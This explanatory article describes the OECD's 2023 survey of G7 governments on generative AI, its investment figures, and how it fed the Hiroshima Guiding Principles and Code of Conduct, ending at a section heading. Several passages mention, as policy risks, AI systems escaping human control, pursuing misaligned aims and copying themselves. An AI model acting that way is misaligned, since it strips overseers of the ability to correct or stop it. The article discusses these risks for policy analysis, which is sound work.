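# The OECD's 2023 report on generative AI for the G7 Hiroshima Process

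## Why the G7 asked for the report and how it was made

The OECD's *G7 Hiroshima Process on Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, published on 7 September 2023, is a 37-page report on how the G7 governments saw generative AI in mid-2023. It presents their answers to a questionnaire and a short overview of the technology's growth. The G7 drew on the report when preparing the principles and code of conduct for AI developers that followed that autumn.

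### The G7, the OECD and generative AI

The G7 is a group of seven rich democracies: Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. The European Union also takes part in its meetings. Each year a different country holds the presidency, hosts the meetings and steers the agenda. Japan held the presidency in 2023. The group has no founding treaty or permanent staff, so it relies on others to write the studies its leaders want.

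The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) is an intergovernmental body in Paris. Its Secretariat collects data and compares policies across the member countries, which include all seven of the G7. The OECD had also already worked on AI policy. In May 2019 it adopted a Recommendation on Artificial Intelligence, whose contents are usually called the OECD AI Principles. *AI に関する国際的なルールメイキングと生成 AI のインパクト*, an October 2023 review of international AI rule-making written in Japanese by 上河辺, describes the Recommendation as the first intergovernmental standard on AI policy. In June 2019 the G20, a wider group that includes China and India, derived its own non-binding AI principles from the Recommendation.

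The Recommendation sets out five principles for AI systems and the people responsible for them, and five recommendations for governments. In the wording current by 2024, which the Capgemini Research Institute's *Towards an Equitable Global Digital Transformation* (2024) reproduces, the principles cover inclusive growth and well-being; human rights and democratic values, including fairness and privacy; transparency and explainability; robustness, security and safety; and accountability. The recommendations for governments cover research funding, the wider conditions for building AI, rules that work across borders, skills and the labour market, and international co-operation. OECD recommendations are not legally binding, but G7 ministers regularly cite this one as common ground.

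Generative AI produces new text, images, sound, video or code, usually in response to a prompt. The best-known systems use foundation models, which are large models that are trained on broad data and that developers can adapt to many tasks. According to the OECD's *The future of artificial intelligence* (2024), the technical turning point came in 2017, when researchers introduced a type of neural network called the transformer. A transformer learns how the elements of a sequence, such as the words in a sentence, depend on one another, and it can process them in parallel. This made it practical to train language models with far more parameters, the numerical weights that define a model. Most people outside the field noticed the change only in late 2022, when the American company OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT.

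Generative AI was hard for governments to deal with. The models made things up convincingly, a fault researchers call hallucination, and developers often could not explain how a model had reached a given output. Training a foundation model took so much computing power, data and specialist labour that few organisations could afford it, and some developers withheld key facts about their models for business reasons. A ministry trying to form a view in early 2023 therefore depended a good deal on what a handful of companies chose to disclose. The OECD had a small head start. According to *Generative AI Issues*, an overview on its AI policy website, it began working on generative AI in 2022 and held two workshops on the subject in April 2023.

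### From two declarations to a questionnaire

G7 ministers asked for a stocktaking before the heads of government did. The digital and technology ministers met in Takasaki, Japan, on 29 and 30 April 2023. In their declaration of 30 April, they recognised a need to take stock quickly of the opportunities and challenges of generative AI. They also planned a forum where the G7 could discuss AI governance, intellectual property, transparency, disinformation and the responsible use of generative AI. *広島ＡＩプロセスについて* (2023), a set of slides by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, which later ran the process, summarises this declaration next to the leaders' communiqué of 20 May. The two lists of subjects match almost item for item.

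At their Hiroshima summit, the G7 leaders instructed the responsible ministers to establish the "Hiroshima AI process" through a working group and to hold discussions on generative AI by the end of the year. The ministers were to work with the OECD and the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI), a body founded in 2020 that brings governments together with outside experts and has its secretariat at the OECD. The report grew out of a sentence in the summit communiqué, in which the leaders wrote of a need to "immediately take stock of the opportunities and challenges of generative AI" (excerpted by Japan's AI Safety Institute, AISI, 2025).

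The leaders left the agenda open, writing that the discussions "could include" the five topics. Privacy and safety were not among these topics, but the governments later raised both as concerns.

The declarations suggest why the leaders took stock first instead of ordering rules straight away. In April the ministers had acknowledged that G7 members took different approaches to AI governance, and had made "interoperability" their aim, meaning that different national systems can work alongside each other. The European Union, for example, was negotiating a binding AI Act, while Japan had spent years developing voluntary guidelines. Knowing which worries the members shared would help the G7 draft something together, and the report's subtitle, *Towards a G7 Common Understanding on Generative AI*, fits that purpose.

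On 30 May, Japan's communications ministry set up the working group with the country's Digital Agency and economy ministry. Its members were the national officials who had prepared the AI part of the Takasaki meeting, so the people who had drafted the April text were also responsible for carrying it out. They first met on 31 May and again on 5 July. In June, Japan sent the G7 members a questionnaire and asked the OECD to analyse the answers, as 上河辺 recounts. The OECD compiled and drafted the report in July and August, and it was published 110 days after the leaders' communiqué.

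The G7's data protection authorities, which are regulators with their own powers, were also working on generative AI in the same weeks. On 21 June, without waiting for the Hiroshima process, they issued a statement insisting that developers and providers must obey existing law and should follow internationally accepted privacy principles.

Japan asked the questions, the governments answered them, and the OECD Secretariat analysed the answers and wrote the text. The survey therefore records what governments thought, or at least what they were willing to tell one another. It did not include companies, researchers or civil society groups, but in September the ministers announced plans to seek their views.

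### Publication and status

The ministers met again by video for one hour on 7 September 2023, and the OECD published the report the same day. *Results of the G7 Digital and Tech Ministers' Meeting* (2023), from the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, lists the seven countries and the EU as participants and the OECD and GPAI as invited organisations. It describes the meeting as a discussion of results at the halfway point.

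In the statement they adopted, the G7 ministers endorsed four things for presentation to their leaders: the OECD report, work towards guiding principles for everyone involved in AI, a code of conduct for organisations developing advanced systems, and joint projects (G7, 2023). They annexed the report as a link to the OECD's online library and described it as "developed by the OECD Secretariat based on input from" the working group.

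The report has a slightly unusual standing because it is an OECD publication that G7 ministers endorsed and made part of their own statement. Library catalogues name the OECD as its corporate author, and the OECD lists it under its Directorate for Science, Technology and Innovation, with a French edition beside the English one. The report is evidence of what G7 members were thinking about when they started, and the ministers wrote that the risks and opportunities it identified would "help inform" their future work. They made their commitments in the statement's passages on principles and the code, rather than by endorsing the report.

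The report is also easy to confuse with another OECD publication of the same month. On 18 September, eleven days later, the OECD opened a new series, the OECD Artificial Intelligence Papers, with *Initial policy considerations for generative artificial intelligence*. In this analytical working paper, Lorenz, Perset and Berryhill (2023) discuss how the technology may affect society, for example by perpetuating bias or distorting public debate and markets, and aim to help policymakers respond. It does not report the G7 questionnaire. The OECD's web page *Generative AI Issues* refers to a September 2023 report written to inform G7 ministers, but the picture at the top shows the cover of the working paper. It is therefore worth checking which of the two one has before citing "the OECD's 2023 report on generative AI".

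### The first chapter: how fast generative AI had grown

The report has two chapters. The first uses data the OECD already held to show how generative AI had developed over time and across countries, giving ministers some common facts before they considered one another's opinions. The second analyses the questionnaire responses, which was the main purpose of the report.

The rise is clearest in investment. The OECD tracks venture capital, money invested in young private companies in the hope of rapid growth, through its online data service, the OECD.AI Policy Observatory. The raw data come from Preqin, a British firm that analyses capital markets. The OECD identifies AI firms by combining Preqin's industry categories with an automated keyword search of company descriptions.

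These data showed that about USD 12 billion of venture capital went into generative AI worldwide in the first half of 2023, the period the report covers. Audrey Plonk, deputy director of the directorate that issued the report, gave that figure in her interview with the Capgemini Research Institute and called it "a big economic shift".

Later OECD estimates confirm the jump but differ on its size. In its 2024 outlook, the OECD put generative AI investment for the whole of 2023 at USD 17.8 billion. Its February 2026 policy brief, *Venture capital investments in artificial intelligence through 2025*, gave a lower figure for 2023 and a higher one for 2022.

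| Estimate | Generative AI, 2022 | Generative AI, 2023 | Share of all AI venture capital, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD, 2024 | USD 1.3 billion | USD 17.8 billion | 18.2% |
| OECD, 2026 | USD 2.8 billion | USD 15.3 billion | 12% |

Investment in generative AI grew almost fourteenfold in a year according to the earlier numbers, and about five and a half times according to the later ones. The OECD warns that such changes are normal, because Preqin often adds deals to its records after the fact, especially small ones, and also improves its methods. The figures available in the summer of 2023 were therefore provisional, but both sets show growth. By the 2026 estimates, venture capital for AI as a whole fell by about half between 2021 and 2023, from USD 257.3 billion to USD 123.6 billion, even as investment in generative AI grew.

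Investment also seems to have been unusually high in the first half of 2023. If generative AI firms received USD 12 billion in those six months, at least two-thirds of the year's total came before July on either estimate. The comparison is rough because the half-year and annual figures come from different versions of the database. Investment then grew more slowly, reaching USD 35.3 billion in 2025, a little more than double the 2023 total in the same series. The G7 governments were filling in their questionnaires when investment was growing fastest, which may help explain the urgent language around them.

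Venture capital figures leave out what large companies spend internally, and companies such as Google and Meta were building some of the leading foundation models with their own money. The omitted spending could be large. An experimental estimate given by the OECD puts AI-related capital formation in the European Union alone at up to EUR 294 billion in 2023, about 2.4 times the venture capital that went to AI firms worldwide that year.

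Comparisons between countries also depend on the measure. The OECD found that China has produced more research publications on AI of all kinds than either the United States or the European Union since mid-2019, and that India more than doubled its output after 2015. The United States is far ahead in venture capital, and its firms attracted about 75% of the money invested in AI companies in 2025, compared with 5% for China. China and India are outside the G7, so ministers looking at a table of publications would have seen that much of the world's AI research was happening in countries that were not part of their process.

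The OECD called the report and the survey "a snapshot in time", indicative of trends in the first half of 2023. The growth figures are now out of date, and current ones are available from the observatory. The governments' answers remain the record of what each G7 member was prepared to tell the others that summer.

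## What the G7 governments said about risks, benefits and priorities

Every government that answered Japan's questionnaire named disinformation as a risk of generative AI, and most named intellectual property violations and threats to privacy. They also agreed on the main benefits, starting with productivity. This agreement was useful to ministers who wanted to write a common text. The number of governments that named a risk is weaker evidence of how dangerous it is, and some people who later cited the survey read too much into that number.

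### Who answered, and how to read the counts

The survey had seven respondents, or eight if the European Union submitted its own answers. One government changing its answer would move a result by 12 to 14 percentage points, so words like "all", "most" and "some" describe the results better than percentages.

The G7 leaders had partly set the agenda in advance. The ministers' September statement (G7, 2023) described the exercise as a stocktaking "based on priorities highlighted in the G7 Hiroshima Leaders' Communiqué". That communiqué included disinformation and intellectual property, so officials who named them in June were agreeing with a list their leaders had just signed. Their answers may still have been sincere, but they would be stronger evidence of officials' concerns if they had been unprompted. Most governments did raise privacy without such a prompt.

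The results also show that each government could name several risks. 上河辺 reports that all respondents named disinformation and the resulting manipulation of opinion, and that most named intellectual property infringement and threats to privacy. The Japanese word for "most" here, *hotondo*, usually means nearly all. If only four of the seven governments named intellectual property and only four named privacy, at least one must have named both, along with disinformation. If six named each, at least five governments shared all three concerns. On that more natural reading, the members had largely the same concerns, and the G7 did not need to choose between its members' priorities.

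### The benefits

In its 2024 outlook, the OECD reports that all G7 members counted productivity gains, innovation and entrepreneurship, and solutions to global challenges among the greatest opportunities. They also stressed health care, the climate crisis and the United Nations Sustainable Development Goals, which are targets for reducing poverty and protecting the environment by 2030.

On productivity, the OECD cites a 2023 Goldman Sachs estimate that generative AI could raise global GDP by 7% over ten years. In health care, the OECD expected AI to improve diagnoses and reduce staff workloads. Most workplaces had barely started using the technology, and the governments had little experience of their own to check these expectations against.

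AI might help the climate by speeding up research on new energy sources, and the OECD points to progress in nuclear fusion. But training and running large models uses energy and water and causes carbon emissions. Few computing providers published figures for AI alone, so the governments could not have known in 2023 whether the net effect on the climate would be good or bad.

The governments expected these gains to reach emerging and developing economies as well, although none of those countries took part in the survey. However, the OECD warned that more complex AI could widen the gap between advanced and emerging economies. It also found that more than half of the open-source training datasets on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data, are in English.

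The ministers did not mention jobs in their examples of concerns. This is a little odd given the unanimous enthusiasm for productivity, because firms often raise productivity by doing the same work with fewer people. The OECD lists disruption of labour markets among the main risks of AI, and notes that it could affect highly paid workers such as programmers, lawyers and doctors.

### The risks

Disinformation was an easy risk to agree on in mid-2023. Anyone could make a realistic image from a text prompt, or new speech from a short recording of someone's voice, and people already struggled to tell some of this material from human work. The governments linked disinformation to the manipulation of opinion, which directly threatens elections and public debate. The respondents were all elected governments, apart from the EU, which answers to elected governments, and this probably helps explain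 why they all included disinformation.

Agreement on intellectual property was shallower, because the term covers at least three disputes. Developers had trained models on huge amounts of copyrighted material from the internet, often without permission, and courts in several countries were considering whether this was legal. A model's output might also infringe someone's copyright, patent or trademark. The third dispute was over who owns that output. According to the OECD, most jurisdictions agreed that nobody could copyright a work made by AI, but national laws differed on much of the rest. Two governments could therefore both name intellectual property as a risk but want opposite rules on training data.

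Generative AI raised a more technical privacy problem besides the presence of personal data in training sets. When an organisation uses personal data to make automated decisions about people, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires it to provide "meaningful information about the logic involved". The organisation may be unable to do this if the decision comes from a large neural network. Existing law already applied to generative AI, but it was not clear how anyone could comply with parts of it.

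The ministers also named fairness, security and safety. The OECD's example of unfairness is image tools that produced sexualised pictures of women but showed men as professional and career-minded. Security and safety, which the ministers listed together, are different problems. An attacker who corrupts a model's training data to make it give false results has breached its security, whereas a model that controls part of a chemical plant can be unsafe just because it is unreliable.

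Besides the governments' opinions, the OECD's 2023 report for the G7 cited a steep rise since 2022 in press reports of incidents and hazards involving generative AI. The OECD's AI Incidents Monitor produces such figures by grouping news articles into separate events. Some of the rise could reflect media attention, because journalists wrote far more about generative AI after ChatGPT appeared. The data are consistent with the governments' worries but do not show which risk was causing the most damage.

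### Priorities and existing measures

The governments' shared worry about disinformation led to a proposal for joint work. The ministers wrote that future projects could include those that members had identified in the OECD report, such as research into how to recognise AI-enabled disinformation, including manipulation by foreign states.

This request was modest and probably realistic. In July 2023, as 上河辺 recounts, the Global Partnership on AI had proposed a stricter rule that would require developers to demonstrate a reliable tool for checking whether a given text or image came from a foundation model before they released that model. But the OECD cites research from the same year suggesting that no reliable method existed, whether it used hidden watermarks or a second neural network trained as a detector. If that research was right, the proposed rule would have blocked every foundation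 model release, and funding more research was the sensible first step.

The OECD's Expert Group on AI Futures, which it consulted separately in 2023, was more ambitious and looked at nearly 70 possible measures. Members who answered a survey agreed on the importance of liability rules for harm caused by AI, a requirement that AI systems identify themselves as AI when they interact with people, and "red lines" that would prohibit certain uses. They also favoured controls on the training and deployment of high-risk AI systems, and research on how to test AI systems. Moratoriums and outright bans had less support.

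The OECD says its G7 report covers the governments' priorities and "their efforts to fill policy gaps". Japan is a good example of the efforts already under way. On 2 June 2023, its privacy regulator cautioned OpenAI about collecting sensitive personal data and about the need to tell people how it would use their data. A week later, the government adopted an intellectual property plan that dealt with generative AI and copyright. In July, the education ministry issued provisional guidelines for schools. By September, the government was also drafting guidelines for businesses to add to its existing voluntary AI guidelines. The draft had separate parts for those who design algorithms, train models, build services, run services or use them at work.

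上河辺's list of Japan's measures includes nothing aimed specifically at disinformation. Privacy had a regulator and copyright had a government office in charge of policy, but no body was clearly responsible for disinformation, much of which comes from abroad. If the same was true in other member countries, it would help explain why they chose disinformation for a joint project and mostly dealt with the other risks at home.

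Support for AI research was already well established. The EU, for example, had allocated EUR 1 billion a year to AI, and the United States was spending billions of dollars on AI research for civilian and military purposes. The ministers accepted that some members would control AI through laws, some through voluntary commitments and some through both.

### How the results changed in the retelling

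The ministers' statement of 7 September lists the concerns in this order: transparency, disinformation, intellectual property, privacy and personal data, fairness, and security and safety. A reader could easily conclude from this that transparency was the governments' biggest concern. The Cabinet Office of Japan's *Ｇ７広島AIプロセス 閣僚級会合の概要* (2023), a one-page summary of the meeting, keeps the same order and labels the concerns shared priority issues and risks.

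Neither text was meant as a ranking. The ministers introduced their list with "for example" and ended it with "amongst others", and the Japanese summary also presents the items as examples. Transparency differs from the other items because a lack of it rarely hurts anyone directly but makes the other problems harder to detect and fix. The leaders had named transparency in May, which may be why the ministers listed it first.

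Without transparency, the list runs from disinformation to intellectual property, privacy and then fairness. Canada's Privacy Commissioner, Philippe Dufresne, gave the same order when he described the survey to the House of Commons industry committee in 2023. According to the record on openparliament.ca, he said the top risk was disinformation, followed by copyright, then privacy, then bias and discrimination. The match suggests that both lists follow the order of the OECD's results, with transparency added to one of them.

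Dufresne used the survey to argue that privacy deserved attention. He told the industry committee that the OECD had "canvassed all of the G7 digital and tech ministers" about the top risks and benefits of AI, and that he agreed with their ranking. On 25 October he made the same point to the ethics committee, saying that disinformation "worried them most" and that "Privacy was third" (openparliament.ca, 2023).

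Dufresne's account is broadly fair, but it differs from the survey in ways that make the finding sound stronger. The ministers had endorsed the report, though a working group of officials supplied the input for it. The questions concerned generative AI, while Dufresne spoke of AI in general. The biggest difference is that the survey counted how many governments named a risk, while Dufresne described how much it worried them. Privacy could come third because slightly fewer governments named it, even if those that did thought it the most serious problem.

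In its 2024 outlook, the OECD described disinformation, intellectual property infringement and privacy breaches as the major threats that G7 members saw "in the near term", a qualification missing from both the ministers' list and Dufresne's testimony. The survey is therefore a poor guide to what the governments feared might happen later, as AI became more capable.

### Loss of control and the 2024 list

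The longer-term fear that attracted most attention in 2023 was loss of control, in which people could no longer correct or stop an AI system that was acting against their interests. Neither this risk nor harmful action that an AI system takes on its own initiative appears in the ministers' list, the OECD's 2024 summary of the answers or 上河辺's account. A government could still have mentioned either one, so their absence from these short lists shows only that neither was among the main shared concerns.

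The omission is unlikely to reflect ignorance of the idea. OECD staff had met privately with AI experts from companies and universities in early 2023, as part of an initiative on "Emerging Global Existential Risks", according to the OECD's workshop notes (2023). By the end of October, the G7 had asked developers in its Code of Conduct to consider the risk of models copying themselves (OECD, *Reporting Framework for the International Code of Conduct*, 2024). A few days later, 28 governments and the EU signed the Bletchley Declaration, which acknowledged that the most capable models could cause "catastrophic harm". Either the governments' concerns broadened quickly after June, or the questionnaire had mostly elicited nearer-term ones.

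A survey that asked governments to rate each risk might have brought out more disagreement. When the OECD asked its Expert Group on AI Futures to rate risks in 2023, loss of control ranked among both the most and the least important, because some experts thought it critical while others thought it a distraction from present harms. The same group ranked the lack of robust methods for aligning AI systems with human values among the most important future risks. A count of how many governments named each risk would miss a split like the one over loss of control, because it wouldn't distinguish governments that had firmly rejected a risk from those that had never considered it.

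The expert group also informed the OECD's *Assessing potential future artificial intelligence risks, benefits and policy imperatives*, published in November 2024, which sets out ten priority risks, including cyberattacks, disinformation, concentration of power, accidents in critical systems, and greater inequality and poverty. According to DataGuidance's *OECD publishes report on future AI risks, benefits, and policy* (2024), the list also covers inadequate attention to safety and misalignment, where an AI system pursues aims that differ from what people want. Misalignment is one possible cause of loss of control.

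| Risk | G7 concerns, 2023 | OECD priority risks, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Disinformation and manipulation | Yes, from every respondent | Yes, together with fraud and harm to democracy |
| Security | Yes, in the ministers' examples | Yes, as more sophisticated cyberattacks |
| Accidents in critical systems | Only under the general heading of safety | Yes |
| Unequal effects on people | Yes, as fairness | Yes, as inequality and poverty |
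| Concentration of power | Not in the ministers' examples | Yes |
| Misalignment | Not in the ministers' examples | Yes |

The table's 2023 column comes from officials answering questions about generative AI, and the 2024 column comes from research and expert advice about the future of AI in general, so differences between them do not show that governments changed their minds. Experts can also raise concentration of power more freely than governments can, since several of the companies concerned are based in a G7 country. The priority given to disinformation is the survey's most solid finding, because officials and experts agreed on it despite being asked different questions.

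## How the report fed the Guiding Principles and the Code of Conduct

The G7 ministers credited the OECD report as an input to both the Guiding Principles and the Code of Conduct. But most of the wording in the two texts is closer to the promises that several AI companies made to the White House in July 2023 than to the report. The report most clearly influenced the G7's plans for research on disinformation, and it may also be one reason the texts include a separate principle on privacy and intellectual property.

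### Ten draft items in September

In their statement of 7 September, the G7 ministers listed ten things that principles for developers "could include". Developers would:

1. take safety measures and consider risks to society before releasing a system
2. look for vulnerabilities after release and reduce them
3. report publicly what a model can do, where it falls short and which uses suit it
4. share information with each other, governments, civil society and academia
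5. write and disclose plans for managing risk, including privacy policies
6. invest in security against both cyberattacks and insiders
7. use watermarks or other techniques that let people identify AI-generated content
8. prioritise research and investment that reduce societal, environmental and safety risks
9. prioritise systems that help with problems such as climate change, health and education
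10. help to develop international technical standards and align with them

Each item was a single line, and Japan's Cabinet Office called the list an outline. The ministers wanted to turn it into principles for developers, and then base a code of conduct on those principles. Principles for everyone else who deploys or uses AI would follow by the end of the year.

The ministers said only that they would "continue to consider" copyright and data protection. So on the day the OECD published the survey, two of the three concerns governments had named most often had no item of their own. Privacy came up only in the item on risk management.

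### Eleven principles in October

On 9 October, G7 officials met informally in Kyoto during the United Nations' yearly Internet Governance Forum and agreed on a draft for public comment, according to the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. The G7's *International Draft Guiding Principles for Organizations Developing Advanced AI systems* kept the ten items in the same order, explained each in a paragraph and added an eleventh on training data.

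The drafters also strengthened several items. Safety measures now applied throughout a system's life, not just before release, and included independent external testing and red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its faults. Developers were to report incidents as well as share information, and to protect their buildings and equipment in addition to their networks. But the item on research no longer mentioned environmental risks.

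The leaders welcomed the final version on 30 October. A comparison of the draft with the G7's *Hiroshima Process International Guiding Principles for Organizations Developing Advanced AI System* shows that the G7 mostly softened the text in between:

- The principles now addressed developers of "the most advanced" AI systems, where the draft had said simply "advanced".
- Developers had to provide ways of identifying AI-generated content only "where technically feasible". This was a reasonable change if, as research from that year suggested, no reliable method existed.
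- The draft had said that the data attached to AI-generated content should not include information about the user. The final text said only that it "need not" do so.

Some changes went the other way. The G7 added evaluation reports to the information that developers should share, and made greater accountability an explicit aim of public reporting.

The eleventh principle changed most. In the draft its title was "Implement appropriate data input controls and audits", and developers were to commit to safeguards on their use of personal data, copyrighted material and any other data that could give a model harmful capabilities. The final title included "protections for personal data and intellectual property", but the text was weaker and gave developers less detail about what to do. It encouraged them to manage the quality of their data to reduce bias, and supported "appropriate transparency"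 about training datasets. The final version dropped the audits and the passage on harmful capabilities.

### From principles to actions

The G7 leaders published the code on the same day as the principles. The *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* repeats the titles of the eleven principles almost word for word and sets out more detailed actions under most of them.

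For example, under the third principle, developers should publish a transparency report for every significant new release. The code lists what the report should contain: details of the developer's evaluations for risks to safety, security, society and human rights; the model's capacities and significant limitations; an assessment of its effects, such as bias or threats to privacy; and the results of red-teaming. A reader could check a published report against that list, which would be difficult with the principle alone.

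Under the action on security, developers should store model weights in a secure environment with limited access, have a process for managing vulnerabilities, review their security regularly and run a programme to detect insider threats. They could offer bounties or prizes to outsiders who report faults after release. They should also train their staff in risk management.

In other places the code adds little. The action on identifying AI-generated content is nearly the same as the principle, apart from a sentence on research. For training data, the code suggests training techniques that preserve privacy and tests to make sure that a system does not reveal confidential data. But it treats transparency less firmly than the principle does, listing it as one of several measures that developers "could" take.

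The Code of Conduct expands most on the first principle. Developers should test their systems in secure environments at several points, especially before release, and keep technical documentation up to date. The G7 also lists seven kinds of risk to consider when designing these tests, including biological weapons and disinformation.

The principles and the code are voluntary. Developers should follow the code's actions in proportion to the risks, but they have a lot of room to judge what is proportionate, and each jurisdiction may apply the code in its own way. The G7 described the code as guidance while governments work on more lasting rules. It also promised to develop ways of monitoring what organisations did, which later led to the OECD's reporting framework.

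### The twelfth principle and the December package

On 1 December, the ministers extended the eleven principles, unchanged, from developers to all "AI actors", including the businesses and individuals who use AI. The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Guiding Principles for All AI Actors* applies them to everyone "when and as relevant and appropriate" and acknowledges that only developers can carry out some parts. Someone who uses a chatbot at work, for example, cannot secure its weights.

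The ministers therefore added a twelfth principle that ordinary users can follow. It encourages people to improve their own digital literacy and, where appropriate, that of others. This includes understanding how AI may worsen risks such as the spread of disinformation. The principle also encourages people to share information about new risks and vulnerabilities.

The same statement completed the Hiroshima AI Process Comprehensive Policy Framework, which consists of the OECD report, the Guiding Principles, the Code of Conduct and joint projects. The projects include the Global Challenge, run with the OECD, the Global Partnership on AI and UNESCO to test ideas for building trust and countering disinformation. In the Japanese translation of the statement, the G7 (2023) also expects the projects to help evaluate both systems that trace where content came from and labels that tell people when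 AI has generated it.

The leaders endorsed the package five days later. In the G7's *Joint Statement—Group of Seven (G–7) Nations Leaders Statement* (2023), which is mostly about wars, trade and climate, they called it "the first successful international framework" of its kind, a generous description given that organisations had barely begun to apply the code. Some later accounts conflate the October and December stages. The background section of *Hiroshima AI Process*, a web page by the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), a civil society group, dates the whole framework to 30 October, although the timeline on the same page correctly gives December.

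### Where the survey's concerns ended up

All the main concerns in the survey have some counterpart in the final texts:

| Concern | September draft | October principles and code | December additions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | Watermarks or similar techniques; plans for joint research | Principle 7 on identifying AI-generated content; a risk to test for under action 1 | Principle 12 on digital literacy; the Global Challenge |
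| Intellectual property | Left for further consideration | Principle 11 | Principle 11 extended to all AI actors |
| Privacy | Disclosure of privacy policies; data protection left for further consideration | Principles 5 and 11; a risk to test for under action 1 | Both principles extended to all AI actors |
| Transparency | Public reporting on models | Principle 3, with a list of contents for reports | Further joint work on transparency |
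| Security | Protection against cyberattacks and insiders | Principle 6, now including physical security | Principle 6 extended to all AI actors |

The match is only limited evidence that the survey influenced the G7. The G7 would probably have covered disinformation, intellectual property and transparency without a survey, because the leaders had already named them in May. Privacy was not on the leaders' list, so the survey may have prompted its inclusion. But the G7's data protection authorities had also pressed for it, and the ministers welcomed their statement in December, so it could have come from them instead.

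The principles also cover only some of the benefits. Health and the climate crisis appear in the ninth principle, whose stated purpose is to support the Sustainable Development Goals. No principle covers productivity, which every government had counted among the greatest opportunities. That makes sense in a text on developing AI responsibly, since companies need little encouragement to sell products that save their customers time.

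### Where the code's risks came from

Many of the risks listed under the code's first action look much more like those in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) than the governments' survey answers, which suggests that the survey was not the main source. The White House document set out the companies' July commitments, including a promise to give particular attention to five areas when red-teaming their models.

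| Risk in the code's first action | In the White House list for red-teaming? | Among the survey concerns cited by ministers? |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Yes, except nuclear | No |
| Offensive cyber capabilities | Yes | Only as "security" |
| Harm to health or safety, including through control of physical systems | Yes, as control of physical systems | Only as "safety" |
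| Models that copy themselves or train other models | Yes, as self-replication | No |
| Bias, discrimination and breaches of the law, including on privacy | Yes, as bias and discrimination | Yes, as fairness and privacy |
| Threats to democratic values and human rights, including disinformation | No | Yes |
| A chain reaction that harms a whole city, field of activity or community | No | No |

The ministers' summary of the OECD report does not mention weapons or self-replicating models, and the OECD's own 2024 summary of the governments' answers does not list them among the main threats. An official might have had biological weapons in mind when writing "security and safety", but the detailed descriptions in the code could not have come from those words. On weapons, both the White House and the G7 were concerned that AI could "lower barriers to entry". On cyberattacks, both added that the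 same capabilities "could also have useful defensive applications".

Disinformation is the main exception. The White House document does not use the word, although the companies did promise to help users recognise AI-generated sound and images. When the G7 adapted the American list, it added this concern, which all its members had shared in the survey. The survey may have had some influence on the addition, but the G7 may simply have been following the leaders' instructions from May.

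### How close the American text was

Each of the companies' eight commitments already had a counterpart among the ten items in the ministers' September draft. Both texts refer to "domains of appropriate and inappropriate use" in their items on public reporting, and both call for "cybersecurity and insider threat safeguards" in their items on security. Only the draft's items on risk management plans and technical standards had no separate matching commitment, though the companies had promised to work on shared standards as part of their commitment on information sharing.

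The code came to resemble the companies' commitments more closely as the G7 added detail. Both suggest "bounty systems, contests, or prizes" for people who report weaknesses. Both also say that programmes to detect insider threats should match the protection companies give their most valuable trade secrets. The late change on user information also brought the code closer to the American wording, which said that data identifying the source of AI-generated content "need not" identify the user. So many matching phrases are very unlikely to be a coincidence.

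The American government also had a reason to bring this text to the G7. In the July document, the White House said it would work with allies on "a strong international code of conduct". It had already consulted 20 governments about the commitments, including those of the other six G7 countries, according to a news article reposted on techwormom.pages.dev. The repost is a weak source, but the claim fits the timing. Inflection AI, one of the companies that had made the commitments, said in *We welcome the G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct* that the code built on promises like those made at the White House and would help them operate globally.

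The G7 broadened the American commitments it drew on. The White House's commitments on particular models covered only generative models more powerful than any then available, and its watermarking commitments covered only sound and images. The G7 applied its principles to the most advanced systems already in use, and to AI-generated content in general. It also covered other people's copyright, whereas the White House document mentioned intellectual property only as something that AI companies needed to protect from theft.

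Other members probably influenced the text as well. The ministers' phrase "placing on the market" is a standard term in EU product law, and the American document does not contain it. Habuka and Socol de la Osa (2025), in *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process*, argue that the code builds on existing policies across the G7 and aligns closely with them. This alignment suggests that the negotiators avoided anything that would conflict with a member's own rules, although it does not show where a given sentence came from.

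### How much influence the report had

The best evidence for the report's influence comes from statements by the G7 and the OECD. In December, the G7 ministers acknowledged its "important role as input to discussions" on both the principles and the code. The OECD says that it "helped inform and structure discussions". The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications also calls it an important input, but in a summary of the ministers' statement, so this is not separate evidence. The ministers commissioned the report and the OECD wrote it, so both had reason to speak well of it, and neither linked it to any particular principle. When the G7 leaders welcomed the principles and the code in their *Joint Statement by Group of Seven (G–7) Nations Leaders* (2023), they cited the ministers' September statement and did not mention the report.

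The report could have influenced the ten draft items even though both were published on the same day. The OECD had drafted it over the summer, so officials could have used the results well before September. They could also have used the American commitments, which appeared in July.

The same working group supplied the OECD's input and handled the wider negotiations, which makes it even harder to tell whether the report influenced the final text. Officials from a government that cared about privacy could say so in the questionnaire and then argue for it in the talks, and the text would match the survey even if nobody had read the report.

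The ministers directly linked only one area of work to the report, the joint research on disinformation, and they did so in September. By December they were planning to evaluate technology for tracing and labelling content. The report was not the only reason for this work, because the Global Challenge was already in preparation when the ministers welcomed the report.

The OECD's claim to have helped "structure" the talks is plausible in a more modest sense. The main text of the September statement opens with the risks and opportunities from the report, then turns to principles and projects. A survey of governments' worries could help ministers agree on which problems to address, but it was unlikely to give developers instructions on how to store model weights or what to put in a transparency report. The American commitments already contained such instructions, and companies had accepted them.

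If the survey changed what the G7 asked of developers, it most likely did so in the eleventh principle. That principle covers two of the survey's leading concerns, intellectual property and privacy, which the ministers had not settled in September, and the American text had no wording on training data for the G7 to adopt. The evidence is still circumstantial, because the leaders' interest in intellectual property and the data protection authorities' campaign on privacy could also explain the principle.

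## How the code has been put into practice

Since April 2025, the OECD has published reports in which companies and other organisations, including Google and OpenAI, describe how they manage risk and apply the G7's Code of Conduct. Taking part is voluntary, and the OECD does not check the answers against what the organisations do. Participants report only limited use of tools for marking AI-generated content. These tools are the code's main technical measure against disinformation, which every G7 government named as a risk in 2023.

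### From surveying governments to questioning companies

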